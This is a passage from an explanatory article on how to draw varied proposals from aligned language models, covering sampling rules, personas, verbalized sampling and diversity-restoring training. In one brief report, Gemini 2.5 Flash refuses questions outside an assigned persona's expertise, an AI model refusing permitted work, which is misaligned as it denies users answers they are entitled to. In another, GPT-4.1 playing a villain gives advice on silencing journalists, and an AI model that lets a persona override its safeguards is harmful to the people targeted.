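Other sampling rules are meant to make high temperatures usable by discarding unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

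Top-p and min-p both remove nonsense, but they can also remove rare good options. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Top-p with $p = 0.95$ discards the third. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets the cutoff at 0.09 and discards both the second and the third. If the program first applies a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, and both rules keep all three tokens. Neither rule adds variety by itself, so any benefit has to come from the higher temperature it makes usable.

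*Turning Up the Heat*, the 2024 paper that introduced min-p, reported gains in both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed its data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and disagreed. The original analysis had left out a third of the human raters' scores, those for plain temperature sampling. With these included and the results corrected for multiple comparisons, min-p was significantly better in one of twelve comparisons, for quality at a temperature of 3. None of the six diversity comparisons was significant. In a second study with human raters, min-p led mainly at high temperatures, where its own quality and diversity scores were lower than at a temperature of 1. There is little reason to expect that changing the sampling rule would give the hospital manager new plans.

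### What more samples can recover

An idea with probability $p$ appears at least once in $n$ independent draws with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. The evening clinic, with a probability of 0.02, needs about 114 draws for a 90% chance of appearing. An idea with a one-in-a-million probability needs about 2.3 million. Repeated sampling therefore suits ideas that are seldom the model's first answer but still have a reasonable probability.

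Programming tasks show both the gain from repeated sampling and its limit, because tests can confirm which answers are right. On HumanEval, Instruct solved 81% of problems in one attempt and 98% in sixteen. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, the base model solved 24% in one attempt and 54% in sixteen, Instruct solved 38% and 53%, and Think solved 44% and 58%. Further training improved the one-attempt results far more than the sixteen-attempt results. The problems still unsolved may need knowledge or skill that the weights lack, although sixteen attempts may be too few to reveal a very small chance of success.

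More samples help least when the model's most likely answer is wrong. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions. In sixteen attempts, the base model gave at least one correct answer to 28.5% of the questions, but Think did so for only 19.3%. Think's most frequent answer was correct 6.9% of the time, compared with 8.6% for a single attempt. If an aligned model usually repeats the common view that crowding is a triage problem, a manager who trusts its most frequent plan will do worse with more samples.

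Temperature cannot correct such a preference, because it never changes the order of the options. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small aligned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, and the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Raising the temperature would only move that figure toward one half, and lowering it would move it toward one. Of the prompting and sampling methods they tried without further training, the best removed only 19% of the error in the model's sampling. Training the model to match stated probabilities lowered its probability of heads to 0.041.

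## Persona and role prompts

An instruction can change how a model ranks possible answers by likelihood, which temperature never does. If the hospital manager adds "answer as the nurse who coordinates discharges", the model conditions on different text, and early discharge may become its most likely plan. The model's weights, including the information they hold about hospitals, stay the same.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of the shift. For a persona $r$, a request $x$ and a plan $y$,

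$$p_\theta(y \mid r, x) = p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_\theta(r \mid y, x)}{p_\theta(r \mid x)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the plan's probability without a persona. The second is larger the more often people like $r$ propose plan $y$ compared with other people. Real models follow the rule only approximately, but it shows how a persona can change the probabilities more than temperature does. In the last section's example, triage had a probability of 0.90, early discharge 0.08 and an evening clinic 0.02. Suppose the second factor is 20 times as large for early discharge as for the other two. The probabilities become about 0.36 for triage, 0.63 for early discharge and 0.01 for the evening clinic. Doubling the temperature only raised early discharge to 0.21, and triage stayed first.

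The evening clinic became a less likely answer in this example. A single persona tends to shift the answers without making them more varied, so the variety has to come from using several personas.

### A comparison with groups of people

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, the source of the fitness-product test in the last section, also contains the most informative study of personas. It starts from the psychology of human creativity. Each person knows a different small part of what people know collectively, so the members of a group start searching for ideas in different places. The researchers call this knowledge partitioning. For example, a birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows the migration season, while a software engineer who prefers sitting might propose a game that rewards exercise. People are also prone to fixation, meaning that a person's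 later ideas resemble their earlier ones.

The researchers argue that a language model has no partitioning by default, because every session draws on the same distribution. It shows something like fixation, because it writes each idea with the previous ones in its context. If the first product is a device that tracks progress, the next few may also combine sensors with feedback. A persona should help with partitioning because it starts a session in an unusual place, but it may worsen fixation because it stays in the context and keeps every later idea near that place.

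To test this, the researchers recruited people online and kept the 99 who had not spent much of the session away from the survey page. Each gave ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time. GPT-4o did the same in three sets of 99 sessions. The first set had no persona. The second had creative personas, mostly founders and executives from the fitness business, such as Chip Wilson, who built the yoga-clothing brand Lululemon. The third had "ordinary" personas, meaning only that the researchers picked them at random from a public collection of over 200,000 invented people instead of choosing them for the task. They included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist.

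The classification from the last section has nine health goals, nine psychological needs and ten product forms, which makes 28 categories and 810 possible combinations. The researchers later repeated the whole experiment with gpt-5.6-sol. In each table cell, the first figure is for GPT-4o and the second is for gpt-5.6-sol.

| Source of ideas | Combinations covered by all ideas | Categories covered by ten first ideas | New categories per further idea |
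|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 89 / 68 | 8.7 / 4.2 | 1.02 / 0.99 |
| Creative personas | 164 / 172 | 12.3 / 13.0 | 0.99 / 0.82 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 / 198 | 14.1 / 13.1 | 0.88 / 0.82 |
| People | 208 | 14.3 | 1.02 |

(The slightly different total of 209 for people, in the temperature test, came from a separate run of the classification.)

The middle column measures partitioning using first ideas, which come before fixation can start. Every idea belongs to three categories, so ten identical ideas would score 3. Without a persona, gpt-5.6-sol scored 4.2, so ten fresh sessions opened with nearly the same product. Ordinary personas brought both models close to the human level. The last column measures fixation. Its maximum is 3, and lower values mean more repetitive sessions. Without a persona, GPT-4o repeated itself about as much as people did, and ordinary personas made it more repetitive,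 as the researchers had predicted. Both kinds of persona made gpt-5.6-sol more repetitive.

Instructing the model to draft short titles and then revise them to be more distinct remedied the fixation. Combining this prompt with ordinary personas raised the total to 264 combinations for GPT-4o and 263 for gpt-5.6-sol, compared with 208 for people.

Whether ordinary personas alone match people depends on the measure. The researchers also computed how far each idea's embedding lay from the average of the others. GPT-4o scored 6.9 without a persona and 8.5 with ordinary personas, while people scored 11.6, so the personas closed only about a third of the gap. The researchers trust the categories more because models describe quite different products in similar words. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, for example, had a cosine similarity of 0.71. But the categories are coarse, so two ideas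 in the same combination can still differ a good deal. Ordinary personas seem to reach about as many kinds of product as people do, but perhaps fewer products within each kind. The study did not rate how useful the ideas were.

Studies of other creative tasks have found similar results. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compared GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with people on short stories, smartphone slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. They divided the average dissimilarity between a model's outputs by the average dissimilarity between people's, so a value of 1 means the model's outputs are as varied as people's. All three models scored below 1 on every kind of task. Azad and Baten then gave a model 32 personality profiles, one for each combination of high and low levels of the five traits psychologists commonly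 use, and found that mixing these profiles could bring the variety of its outputs closer to the human level. In *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming* (2025), agents with personas from different fields also produced more varied and more complete sets of ideas.

### Why ordinary people make better prompts than famous innovators

The fitness study predicted that, for creative tasks, asking a model to answer as Steve Jobs would work worse than asking it to answer as a random stranger. It describes a persona as a "sampling cue", which affects where in the model's distribution a session begins but transfers none of the named person's talent. Famous innovators appear together in the same articles and lists, so their names lead to nearby starting points. Strangers such as a library campaigner and an ink chemist are rarely mentioned together, so their starting points should be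 further apart.

GPT-4o's first ideas fit this explanation, covering 12.3 categories with creative personas and 14.1 with ordinary ones. But the comparison doesn't isolate fame, because most of the creative personas worked in the same industry and many of their descriptions named an existing product, such as connected bikes with live classes. Ninety-nine famous people from unrelated fields might have covered as many categories as the ordinary personas.

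The advantage of ordinary personas over creative ones is also shrinking. With gpt-5.6-sol, the gap in combinations fell from 44 to 26, the two kinds of persona did equally well on first ideas, and creative personas were slightly ahead on the average difference between pairs of ideas. Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro were similarly mixed. Ordinary personas produced 215 combinations and creative ones 196, but creative personas had a small lead on pairwise difference. The researchers suggest that newer models follow any persona more closely, so each founder leads to more distinct ideas. For a designer using a current model, choosing between ordinary and creative personas matters much less than using personas at all.

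The account of why models lack partitioning in the first place is less convincing. The researchers blame pretraining, which merges the text of millions of people into one distribution, as well as the later training on preferences. Merging alone should not narrow the answers, however. If the default distribution were a blend over speakers, then

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_r p_\theta(r \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid r, x),$$

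and each fresh session would amount to picking a speaker at random and then one of that speaker's answers. Ninety-nine sessions would be about as varied as 99 speakers, and random personas would add little. Since they add a great deal, the default of an aligned model is evidently far from such a blend. The more likely cause is the later training. This also fits the collapse in gpt-5.6-sol's first ideas, which the researchers themselves tentatively put down to recent changes in post-training.

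### Choosing personas that lie far apart

If personas are chosen at random, 99 sessions will include some unusual ones, but five sessions may include several similar ones, such as three kinds of software developer. To choose a small set, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, embed every persona description and measure the distances between the descriptions, without considering the task.

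One of their methods picks from a fixed pool the set $S$ of $k$ personas whose closest pair is as far apart as possible:

$$\max_{|S| = k}\ \min_{p \neq p' \in S} d(p, p').$$

The program sorts all pairs of personas by distance and links them one at a time, starting with the farthest. It stops as soon as some $k$ personas are all linked to one another, because any other set of $k$ would contain a pair at least as close as the closest pair in this set.

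A second method instead chooses personas for coverage, so that 90% of the pool lies near at least one of them. This conflicts with choosing personas that are far apart. Only 0.5% of the pool lay within the same radius of the most widely separated set, because that set consisted of unusual personas from the edges of the pool. The closest pair in the coverage set was about half as far apart as the closest pair in the separated set (10.5 against 21.0). A set that represents the hospital's staff well is therefore unlikely to produce the widest range of plans.

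The other two methods invent new personas. One samples them evenly across the regions of the embedding space. The other, which Moon and colleagues call evolutionary, starts from the most isolated descriptions in the pool. A language model rewrites these using written feedback on how isolated they are. The program keeps valid results that lie far from the rest, discards near-duplicates, and repeats the process. Finally, the selection method above picks the most widely separated personas from the enlarged pool.

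The main test was the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of a common object such as a tin can. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, gave 25 uses per object in each condition. The response diversity score was 1.42 with the plain task prompt, 1.54 with random personas (a gain of 8.7% over the plain prompt) and 2.53 with evolved personas (a gain of 78.8%). Nearly all of the gain from evolved personas therefore came from the choice of personas.

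That percentage depends on an unusual measure, the size of the region that the responses' embeddings occupy after projection to five dimensions. The outermost responses determine this size, so a few strange answers can raise it considerably. The number of distinct categories per valid use is easier to interpret. It rose by 49.5%, which works out to an increase from roughly 7 kinds of use among 25 with the plain prompt to between 10 and 11 with evolved personas. Ratings of usefulness fell by 5%, and 98.5% of the responses were still valid.

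Evolved personas alone increased diversity, but Moon and colleagues got a larger increase by adding them to a prompt that directly requests creativity. The personas raised that prompt's diversity score by 18.6%, to 6.11, which implies that it scored about 5.2 without them. The combination lowered usefulness more, however, to a rating of about 3.4, compared with 4.1 for the evolved personas alone.

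Random personas helped much more on Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended questions. The Vendi Score of 50 responses was 1.39 with the plain prompt, 2.17 with random personas and 2.81 with evolved ones. Even 2.81 is low for 50 responses, although absolute scores depend heavily on the embedding model.

Moon and colleagues prove that their selection method finds the best set of persona descriptions in its pool and that their sampler eventually visits all reachable regions equally often. They acknowledge that they have no such guarantee for the evolutionary search, which produced the largest gain, and that the theorems do not cover the responses, since distant personas may still give the same answer. In the experiments, more widely separated sets did tend to give more varied responses, with a correlation of 0.55 on Infinity-Chat and 0.40 on the Alternative Uses Task, where the confidence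 interval included zero. The matched comparisons are more persuasive, because replacing a coverage set with a widely separated one increased the variety of responses in all 12.

### Detail, depth and stereotypes

Describing personas in more detail may not make a model's answers more varied. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 answer 100 creative-writing requests with long persona descriptions, with the same descriptions cut to their first clause, and with no persona. For example, "A PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". Personas made the wording somewhat more varied, but the long descriptions did no better than the short ones. DeepSeek's answers under the long and short versions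 of a persona had an average cosine similarity of 0.79.

The test measured variety across 100 answers to 100 different requests. Much of that variety comes from the requests themselves, so the test doesn't show how much five long personas would differ on one request. It also found that answers under the two versions tended to be more alike when the request was longer, with a correlation of 0.36. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that a detailed request overrides the persona. If the hospital manager pastes in three pages of instructions, the nurse and economist personas may write much the same plan.

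A persona can also change the voice of an answer and little else. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models personas such as the Harry Potter villain Lord Voldemort, then scored how fully each model spoke as the character and how much its behaviour on moral questions changed. For most combinations of model, persona and method of giving the persona, the model scored high on speaking as the character but its behaviour changed little. GPT-4.1 called itself Voldemort whether it was given a short instruction or a few biographical examples. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, it gave advice after the instruction but refused after the examples.

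Models also differed in how deeply they adopted personas from a short instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35. A set of personas that works on one model may therefore do little on another. The behaviour score mostly measures harmful conduct, so it would miss a useful difference between a nurse's plan and an accountant's. A proposal written convincingly in a nurse's voice is no evidence that its content differs from that of other proposals.

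When a persona prompt does change the content of a response, it may push it toward a stereotype. Kambhatla and colleagues cite several studies in which persona prompts misrepresented, flattened or caricatured the groups they were meant to portray. This is expected because a persona prompt makes a model more likely to produce whatever its training text associates with that kind of person, and much of that text comes from outsiders. A model prompted to act as a nurse may discuss triage and bedside care, which are common in popular accounts of nursing, without mentioning the morning meeting where staff look for free beds. Using several personas can therefore produce plans that differ from one another but are all predictable.

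### Accuracy and group performance

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, tried instructions such as "You are a world-class physics expert" on difficult academic questions and found no reliable gain in accuracy, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They tested six models on hundreds of graduate-level questions, with 25 attempts at each question for every combination of model and prompt, according to Wharton's summary of the research, *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*. Assigning expertise in the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refused to answer because the question lay outside its assigned expertise. Telling a model that it was a toddler consistently lowered its accuracy.

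A persona can thus suppress knowledge that the weights contain, but it rarely improves on the model's default performance. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that personas matter less now than when language models first appeared. Still, asking for plans is different from asking for the right answer. According to the Wharton summary, a compliance officer and a sales executive point out different risks and opportunities. The summary treats this as a matter of style, but such differences are much of what the designer wants from a set of proposals.

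The evidence on which persona does best is shaky too. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) had small open models answer multiple-choice questions as 41 personas, including a biologist, a Democrat and a disabled person. It tested each persona under 48 settings, which combined four wordings of the persona, four ways of presenting the question and three temperatures. The best and worst personas changed with the settings, and the presentation of the question mattered more than the temperature. Of the questions that a persona answered correctly in at least one setting, the largest model, with 14 billion weights, answered only about 47% correctly in all 48. Requiring correct answers in every setting is a strict test, and larger models were more consistent than smaller ones. But a designer who tries ten personas under one wording and keeps the most accurate may be choosing a persona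 that did best only because of that wording.

Evidence on personas in groups of agents is mixed. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had ten copies of GPT-4.1 play a guessing game. Each agent named a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react alike, the total swings back and forth past the target, so groups do better when their agents behave differently. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 with personas, and 200 with personas plus an instruction to think about what the others might do. Personas made the differences between agents' guesses more stable, and one agent cited its experience "corraling cattle" as a reason to start in the middle. Yet success rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions.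 Riedl's replications with more capable models from three other developers look more favourable to personas, so the null result may not be general. The game is also weak evidence about whether personas vary ideas, because a rancher's background has no bearing on which number to name.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, found that giving small models varied personas slightly lowered their teams' average accuracy. The personas varied in gender, age, ethnicity and type of job, and the teams answered questions on common sense, strategy, social situations and hate speech. Accuracy fell by 1.35 percentage points in teams that debated and voted, and by 0.3 points in teams with a leader. The voting teams improved at recognising implicit hate speech, where a person's background might affect the judgement, but did worse on everyday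 social situations. The results therefore only weakly support the idea that personas help when they are relevant to the task.

### What makes a set of personas work

Distance between personas has the best support as a source of variety. Moon and colleagues show its effect directly in matched comparisons. To check for it, the researchers in the fitness study recommend judging a set of personas by the spread of the first ideas it produces, not by how realistic or elaborate any one persona is. Job titles can sound different without being far apart. Lu and colleagues found that consultant, analyst and reviewer all lie near the default Assistant.

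The case for choosing personas relevant to the task is more indirect. Personas of random strangers did well on fitness products, where almost anyone's experience could lead to a product idea. Hospital waiting times are a narrower subject, and an ink chemist persona may produce only an odd metaphor for the triage plan. In the guessing game and in Muralidharan and colleagues' tests, most of the assigned traits had little to do with the task, and the groups gained little or nothing. The fitness study's researchers suggest that firms use custom personas that are relevant but differ in their circumstances, such as a mother returning to exercise after childbirth, a physical therapist, a rural user without a gym and a competitive powerlifter.

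These four people would attend to different obstacles, which is probably the most useful property to aim for. The five hospital personas in the first section had different professions but shared a blind spot. The manager could instead choose personas by their responsibilities: a dispatcher who decides where ambulances go, a laboratory supervisor, a bed manager who has to find a ward place by evening, a pharmacist who prepares medicines for patients going home, and the head of a care home that takes recovering patients. The last three deal with people leaving the hospital, so they are likely to raise the shortage of beds if the model knows about it, as most language models should.

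This method depends on the designer's own suspicions, since somebody who never suspected the wards would not think of a bed manager. A partial solution is to work from a map of the whole process, such as the review's division into input, throughput and output, and to assign at least one persona to each part. The manager can then ask each persona for a single plan, remove the names and differences in voice, and have a colleague sort the plans by how they are supposed to work. If the dispatcher and the laboratory supervisor both propose faster triage, one of them is redundant and can be replaced. Adding a few randomly chosen personas takes little effort and helps guard against gaps in the map, though they use the same model weights as the rest.

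## Other ways to draw varied proposals from one aligned model

A persona prompt changes who is supposed to be answering, but a designer can also change the request. The hospital manager can ask for five plans and an estimate of how likely each one is, instead of asking for one plan. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave the method that name because the model puts a probability distribution into words.

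### Asking for answers with probabilities

The prompt instructs the model to return several responses, usually five, and to write a probability next to each. It also instructs the model to sample either from the whole range of possible responses or only from the unlikely ones, for instance those with a probability below 0.10. If a program needs a single answer, as in a simulated conversation, it can pick response $i$ with probability $\hat p_i / \sum_j \hat p_j$, where $\hat p_i$ is the probability the model wrote for it, or it can ignore these probabilities and pick uniformly at random. If judges want a set of proposals, the program can pass on all the responses.

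The method relies on a gap between what aligned models can describe and what they can sample. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. In 200 separate calls it answered A every time. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. They measured the error as the total variation distance between the model's distribution $p$ and the target $q$,

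$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|,$$

which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. Over five tasks of this kind the average error was 0.52 with separate calls. It was 0.03 when one call asked for a list of example draws, and also 0.03 when one call asked for a table of probabilities.

Separate calls fail because each one starts afresh, so the model can produce a 70–30 split only by giving the token "A" a probability of 0.7. Training a model to follow instructions pushes the probabilities of such deciding tokens toward 0 or 1. On some targets, the log probabilities of the top two tokens differed by more than 14. Flattening that to a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 16.5, but the interface allows at most 2. A description avoids the problem because it contains the whole distribution in one text. The correct text can then also be the most likely one, so even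 a model that always writes its most likely text can write a varied list.

Asking a model directly for a distribution can also match real opinions better than pooling answers from personas. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 American survey questions, each as 100 personas, and compared the pooled answers with the real results. The average error was 0.46, and matching the personas to actual respondents did not reduce it. Asking directly for the distribution of answers, with one call per question and no personas, reduced the error to 0.22. Zhang and colleagues found that when Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, its numbers were close to how often each state appears in a public collection of pretraining text. Plain requests for a state kept returning the same few states, such as California and Texas.

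### How much the probabilities add

In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised the mean embedding distance between answers to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its value under direct requests. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | Separate requests | A list of five | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
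| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain in variety for jokes but almost none for stories, where the gain came from asking for probabilities too. When a story had to open with "Without a goodbye", three direct requests each produced a woman called Elara who had vanished from her partner's bed. Verbalized sampling produced stories about a friend's curt email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song.

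Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Asking for several answers at once lowered quality somewhat, more so in smaller models. Quality fell further when one call had to produce too many answers, so the researchers mostly asked for five per call. On poems, having the model reason before writing the list gave the most variety and kept quality high. Lowering the probability limit in the prompt increased variety further.

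Most of these tests measure only variety, but in one, researchers examined whether it was useful. They generated 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each method and further trained three small models on each set. Before this training, the models averaged 32.8% on three benchmarks. The average fell to 30.6% after training on questions from separate requests, but rose to 34.3% with questions from a plain list and 36.1% with questions from verbalized sampling.

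*No Single Best Model for Diversity* found that, on simple questions with many right answers, a plain request to list all the answers did about as well as verbalized sampling or better. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o reached a coverage of 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Zhang and colleagues had found that verbalized sampling did better on similar questions, but their plain prompt asked for 20 answers at a time, which is probably a weaker comparison than asking for all of them.

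In the other study, by Arabi and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-weight model could usually name the distribution it was supposed to follow, but the probabilities it wrote out were as wrong as its draws. Verbalized sampling cut the sampling error only from 0.589 to 0.518. The method needs a model capable enough to describe the distribution in numbers. When a model can list all the relevant facts, asking for probabilities as well may add nothing.

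### Lists, follow-up requests and choosing an approach first

A list works because each answer conditions on the ones before it. For $k$ answers in one context,

$$p_\theta(y_1, \dots, y_k \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

With five separate sessions, every factor becomes $p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, so nothing discourages the fifth session from repeating the first. A list discourages repetition because a repeated item is unlikely text there. Asking for "another one, different from those above" in a follow-up turn also discourages repetition. The earlier experiment that kept prompting models for more names used this kind of request.

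Showing the earlier answers also risks the fixation seen in the fitness-product study. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, measured how much such prompts increase variety. They had aligned models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language-model judge labelled each story by location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes, and the variety score was the entropy of the labels. Writing several stories in one context, with an instruction to vary them, raised the score most. They also tried sampling an idea first and then writing the story from it. No prompt raised the aligned models' scores to those of their base models, and the gap tended to widen as the models grew.

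Choosing an idea first splits the work into two steps. If $z$ is an approach, such as "free ward beds", the chance of a plan is

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid z, x).$$

If each session picks its own approach, $p_\theta(z \mid x)$ is as lopsided as before and most sessions will pick triage. It should work better to have the model list the approaches together, then write a full plan for each in a fresh session. Listing them together discourages repeats, and the fresh sessions keep the details of one plan out of the next. The most successful prompt in the fitness-product study used a similar order, beginning with short titles.

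### One request under two methods

Suppose the manager asks a capable model for plans to cut waiting times in the emergency department. With verbalized sampling, one call returns five plans and their probabilities. With the approach-first method, one call lists five points at which patients wait, and five more calls each write a plan for one of them. The two sets might look like this (the plans and numbers are invented):

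| Verbalized sampling | Approach first |
|---|---|
| A senior doctor at the triage desk (0.35) | *Before arrival:* ambulance crews phone a doctor who can book a clinic visit for the next day |
| A separate stream for minor injuries (0.25) | *First assessment:* two nurses assess patients in parallel during the evening peak |
| Faster laboratory results (0.18) | *Test results:* a technician runs common tests inside the department |
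| An evening clinic next door (0.12) | *A specialist's opinion:* emergency doctors may admit patients without waiting for one |
| Ward patients discharged before noon (0.10) | *A ward bed:* patients going home wait for medicines and transport in a lounge |

Both sets contain a plan that frees ward beds, which five separate requests would probably have missed. With verbalized sampling, the early-discharge plan is always included if the program passes on the whole list. But if it holds five sessions and draws one plan from each list by the stated probabilities, the plan is missing in $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of cases.

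The judges should not see the probabilities. The 0.35 is a rough estimate of how typical the triage plan is as an answer, and it has no bearing on whether the plan would work at this hospital. A judge who mistook it for confidence would favour the conventional plan. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for a "percentage" or a "confidence" instead of a "probability" also increased variety, which suggests that asking for a number works partly by prompting the model to vary its answers.

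The approach-first set depends on the opening question. "Where do patients wait?" naturally brings up the wards, because some patients are waiting for a bed. "What could our staff do faster?" might produce five ways to speed up treatment and no mention of beds.

### Random strings and reworded requests

Another prompting method, from the 2025 paper *String Seed of Thought*, has the model write a random string and then work out its answer from the string by a fixed rule. Suppose the manager's five approaches are numbered 0 to 4 and the model writes "qf7zr2". If letters count by their place in the alphabet, the characters add up to 17 + 6 + 7 + 26 + 18 + 2 = 76. Dividing by 5 leaves a remainder of 1, so the model writes a plan for approach 1.

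This should fail if models cannot produce random numbers, and Jang and colleagues found that they can't. When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52%. Having it reason through a sampling procedure barely reduced the error, because the random number inside the procedure was just as biased. A long string can do better because small biases cancel. Suppose each character is odd with probability $r$, independently of the others. The sum of $m$ characters is then odd with probability

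$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - (1 - 2r)^m\big).$$

If each character has an 80% chance of being odd ($r = 0.8$), the sum of ten independent characters is odd 49.7% of the time. A model's characters are not independent, so it probably needs more than ten. The *String Seed of Thought* experiments fit this explanation, since randomness improved as the model's reasoning got longer. The method came close to the requested probabilities but worked best on highly capable models. If the approaches are already listed, a designer can use an ordinary program to draw the random number.

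Rewording the request between calls also makes a model's answers more varied when it would otherwise repeat the same one. On five open-ended survey tasks and four small aligned models, Jang and colleagues found that paraphrasing the question raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 on average, or about 2.7 times as many effective answers. Changing only spaces, punctuation and similar surface details raised it by 0.01.

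### Training a model to sample what it states

Prompts leave the weights alone, and so they leave the model's lopsided probabilities in place. Arabi and colleagues changed the weights instead. They gave a model a target distribution $q$ and trained it to reduce the squared distance

$$\sum_x \big(\pi_\theta(x) - q(x)\big)^2,$$

where $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the model's probability of outcome $x$. The training draws 64 answers to the same prompt and rewards each one separately. Answer $i$, with outcome $x_i$, earns

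$$A_i = 2\big(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big),$$

where $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other 63 answers that gave the same outcome. Take the coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, and suppose 41 of the 64 answers are heads. Each heads earns $2(0.005 - 40/63) \approx -1.26$ and each tails earns $2(0.995 - 22/63) \approx 1.29$, so training makes tails more likely. Giving all 64 answers one shared score would teach nothing, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and every answer would end up with zero.

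The test covered 100 targets from five families of distributions that were not used in training. Training with the separate rewards reduced the median error from 0.589 to 0.376, not counting the error that a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. Ordinary training on the stated probabilities reduced it to 0.406, but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 10 points and its score on following instructions by 23. With the separate rewards, those scores changed by 0.1 and 1.6 points. A later run on survey opinions and draws from an urn lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points.

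The method works only with a finite set of outcomes, and Arabi and colleagues leave free text to future work. It could help a model choose fairly among five listed approaches, but it cannot yet spread probability over all possible hospital plans.

### Keeping the variety of pretraining

Springer and colleagues start from the two-step formula above, in which a model settles on a topic or approach $z$ and then writes the answer. They argue that instruction training should change how the model writes an answer given $z$, but should leave the range of $z$ as pretraining left it. Their target is

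$$P(y \mid x) = \int R(z \mid x)\, Q^\star(y \mid x, z)\, dz,$$

with $R$ taken from pretraining and $Q^\star$ from instruction training.

A language model tags each chunk of the pretraining text with its topic, domain, people, places and so on, and the tags go before the text. A new model trained on the tagged text learns to write tags and then text that fits them. Instruction training keeps the tags in the examples but leaves them out of the error calculation, so the model's habits in choosing tags hardly change. In use, the model writes a few tags before each answer, which amounts to a built-in approach-first prompt.

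On the "Once upon a time" test, the standard base model with 2.5 billion weights scored 8.56. Ordinary instruction training lowered the score to 6.88, while the tagged version scored 8.30, recovering about 85% of the loss. The tagged version averaged 62.3% accuracy on a set of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, against 62.4% for the ordinary version. The main drawback is that someone has to tag the pretraining text. Without tagged pretraining, variety stayed close to that of ordinary training, so the method can't restore variety to an existing model that was pretrained without tags. The experiments also didn't test models larger than 2.5 billion weights or include preference training, which itself reduces variety.

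Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, avoid the usual instruction training altogether. They collected more than 90 tasks in which answers naturally vary, such as people's opinions, poems of a given form or draws from a numerical distribution. They held some of these tasks back for testing and trained base models on the rest. Each training sequence has a description $d$ followed by many answers in random order, and the model learns to predict only the answers:

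$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{j} \ln p_\theta(y_j \mid d, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

The model predicts the first answer from the description alone. It does best by matching its probabilities to how often each answer occurs in the data, because putting all its probability on one answer incurs a large loss whenever the data contain a different one.

The main test had 22 tasks whose answers a program could check. Given only a description of each task and 100 attempts, models trained this way produced 36.7 distinct valid answers on average, compared with 11.7 for the developers' instruction-tuned versions and 5.8 for the base models. More than 60% of their answers were valid, against more than 70% for the instruction-tuned versions. When people judged answers to open-ended questions, the trained model beat its base model on one set and roughly matched it on another. Many questions in the second set had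 conditions, such as a length of five words, which the trained model often ignored. Its general abilities stayed near those of the base model and below those of the instruction-tuned version. These weaknesses might make it unsuitable for a manager whose request has many constraints.

### Rewarding answers that are good and rare

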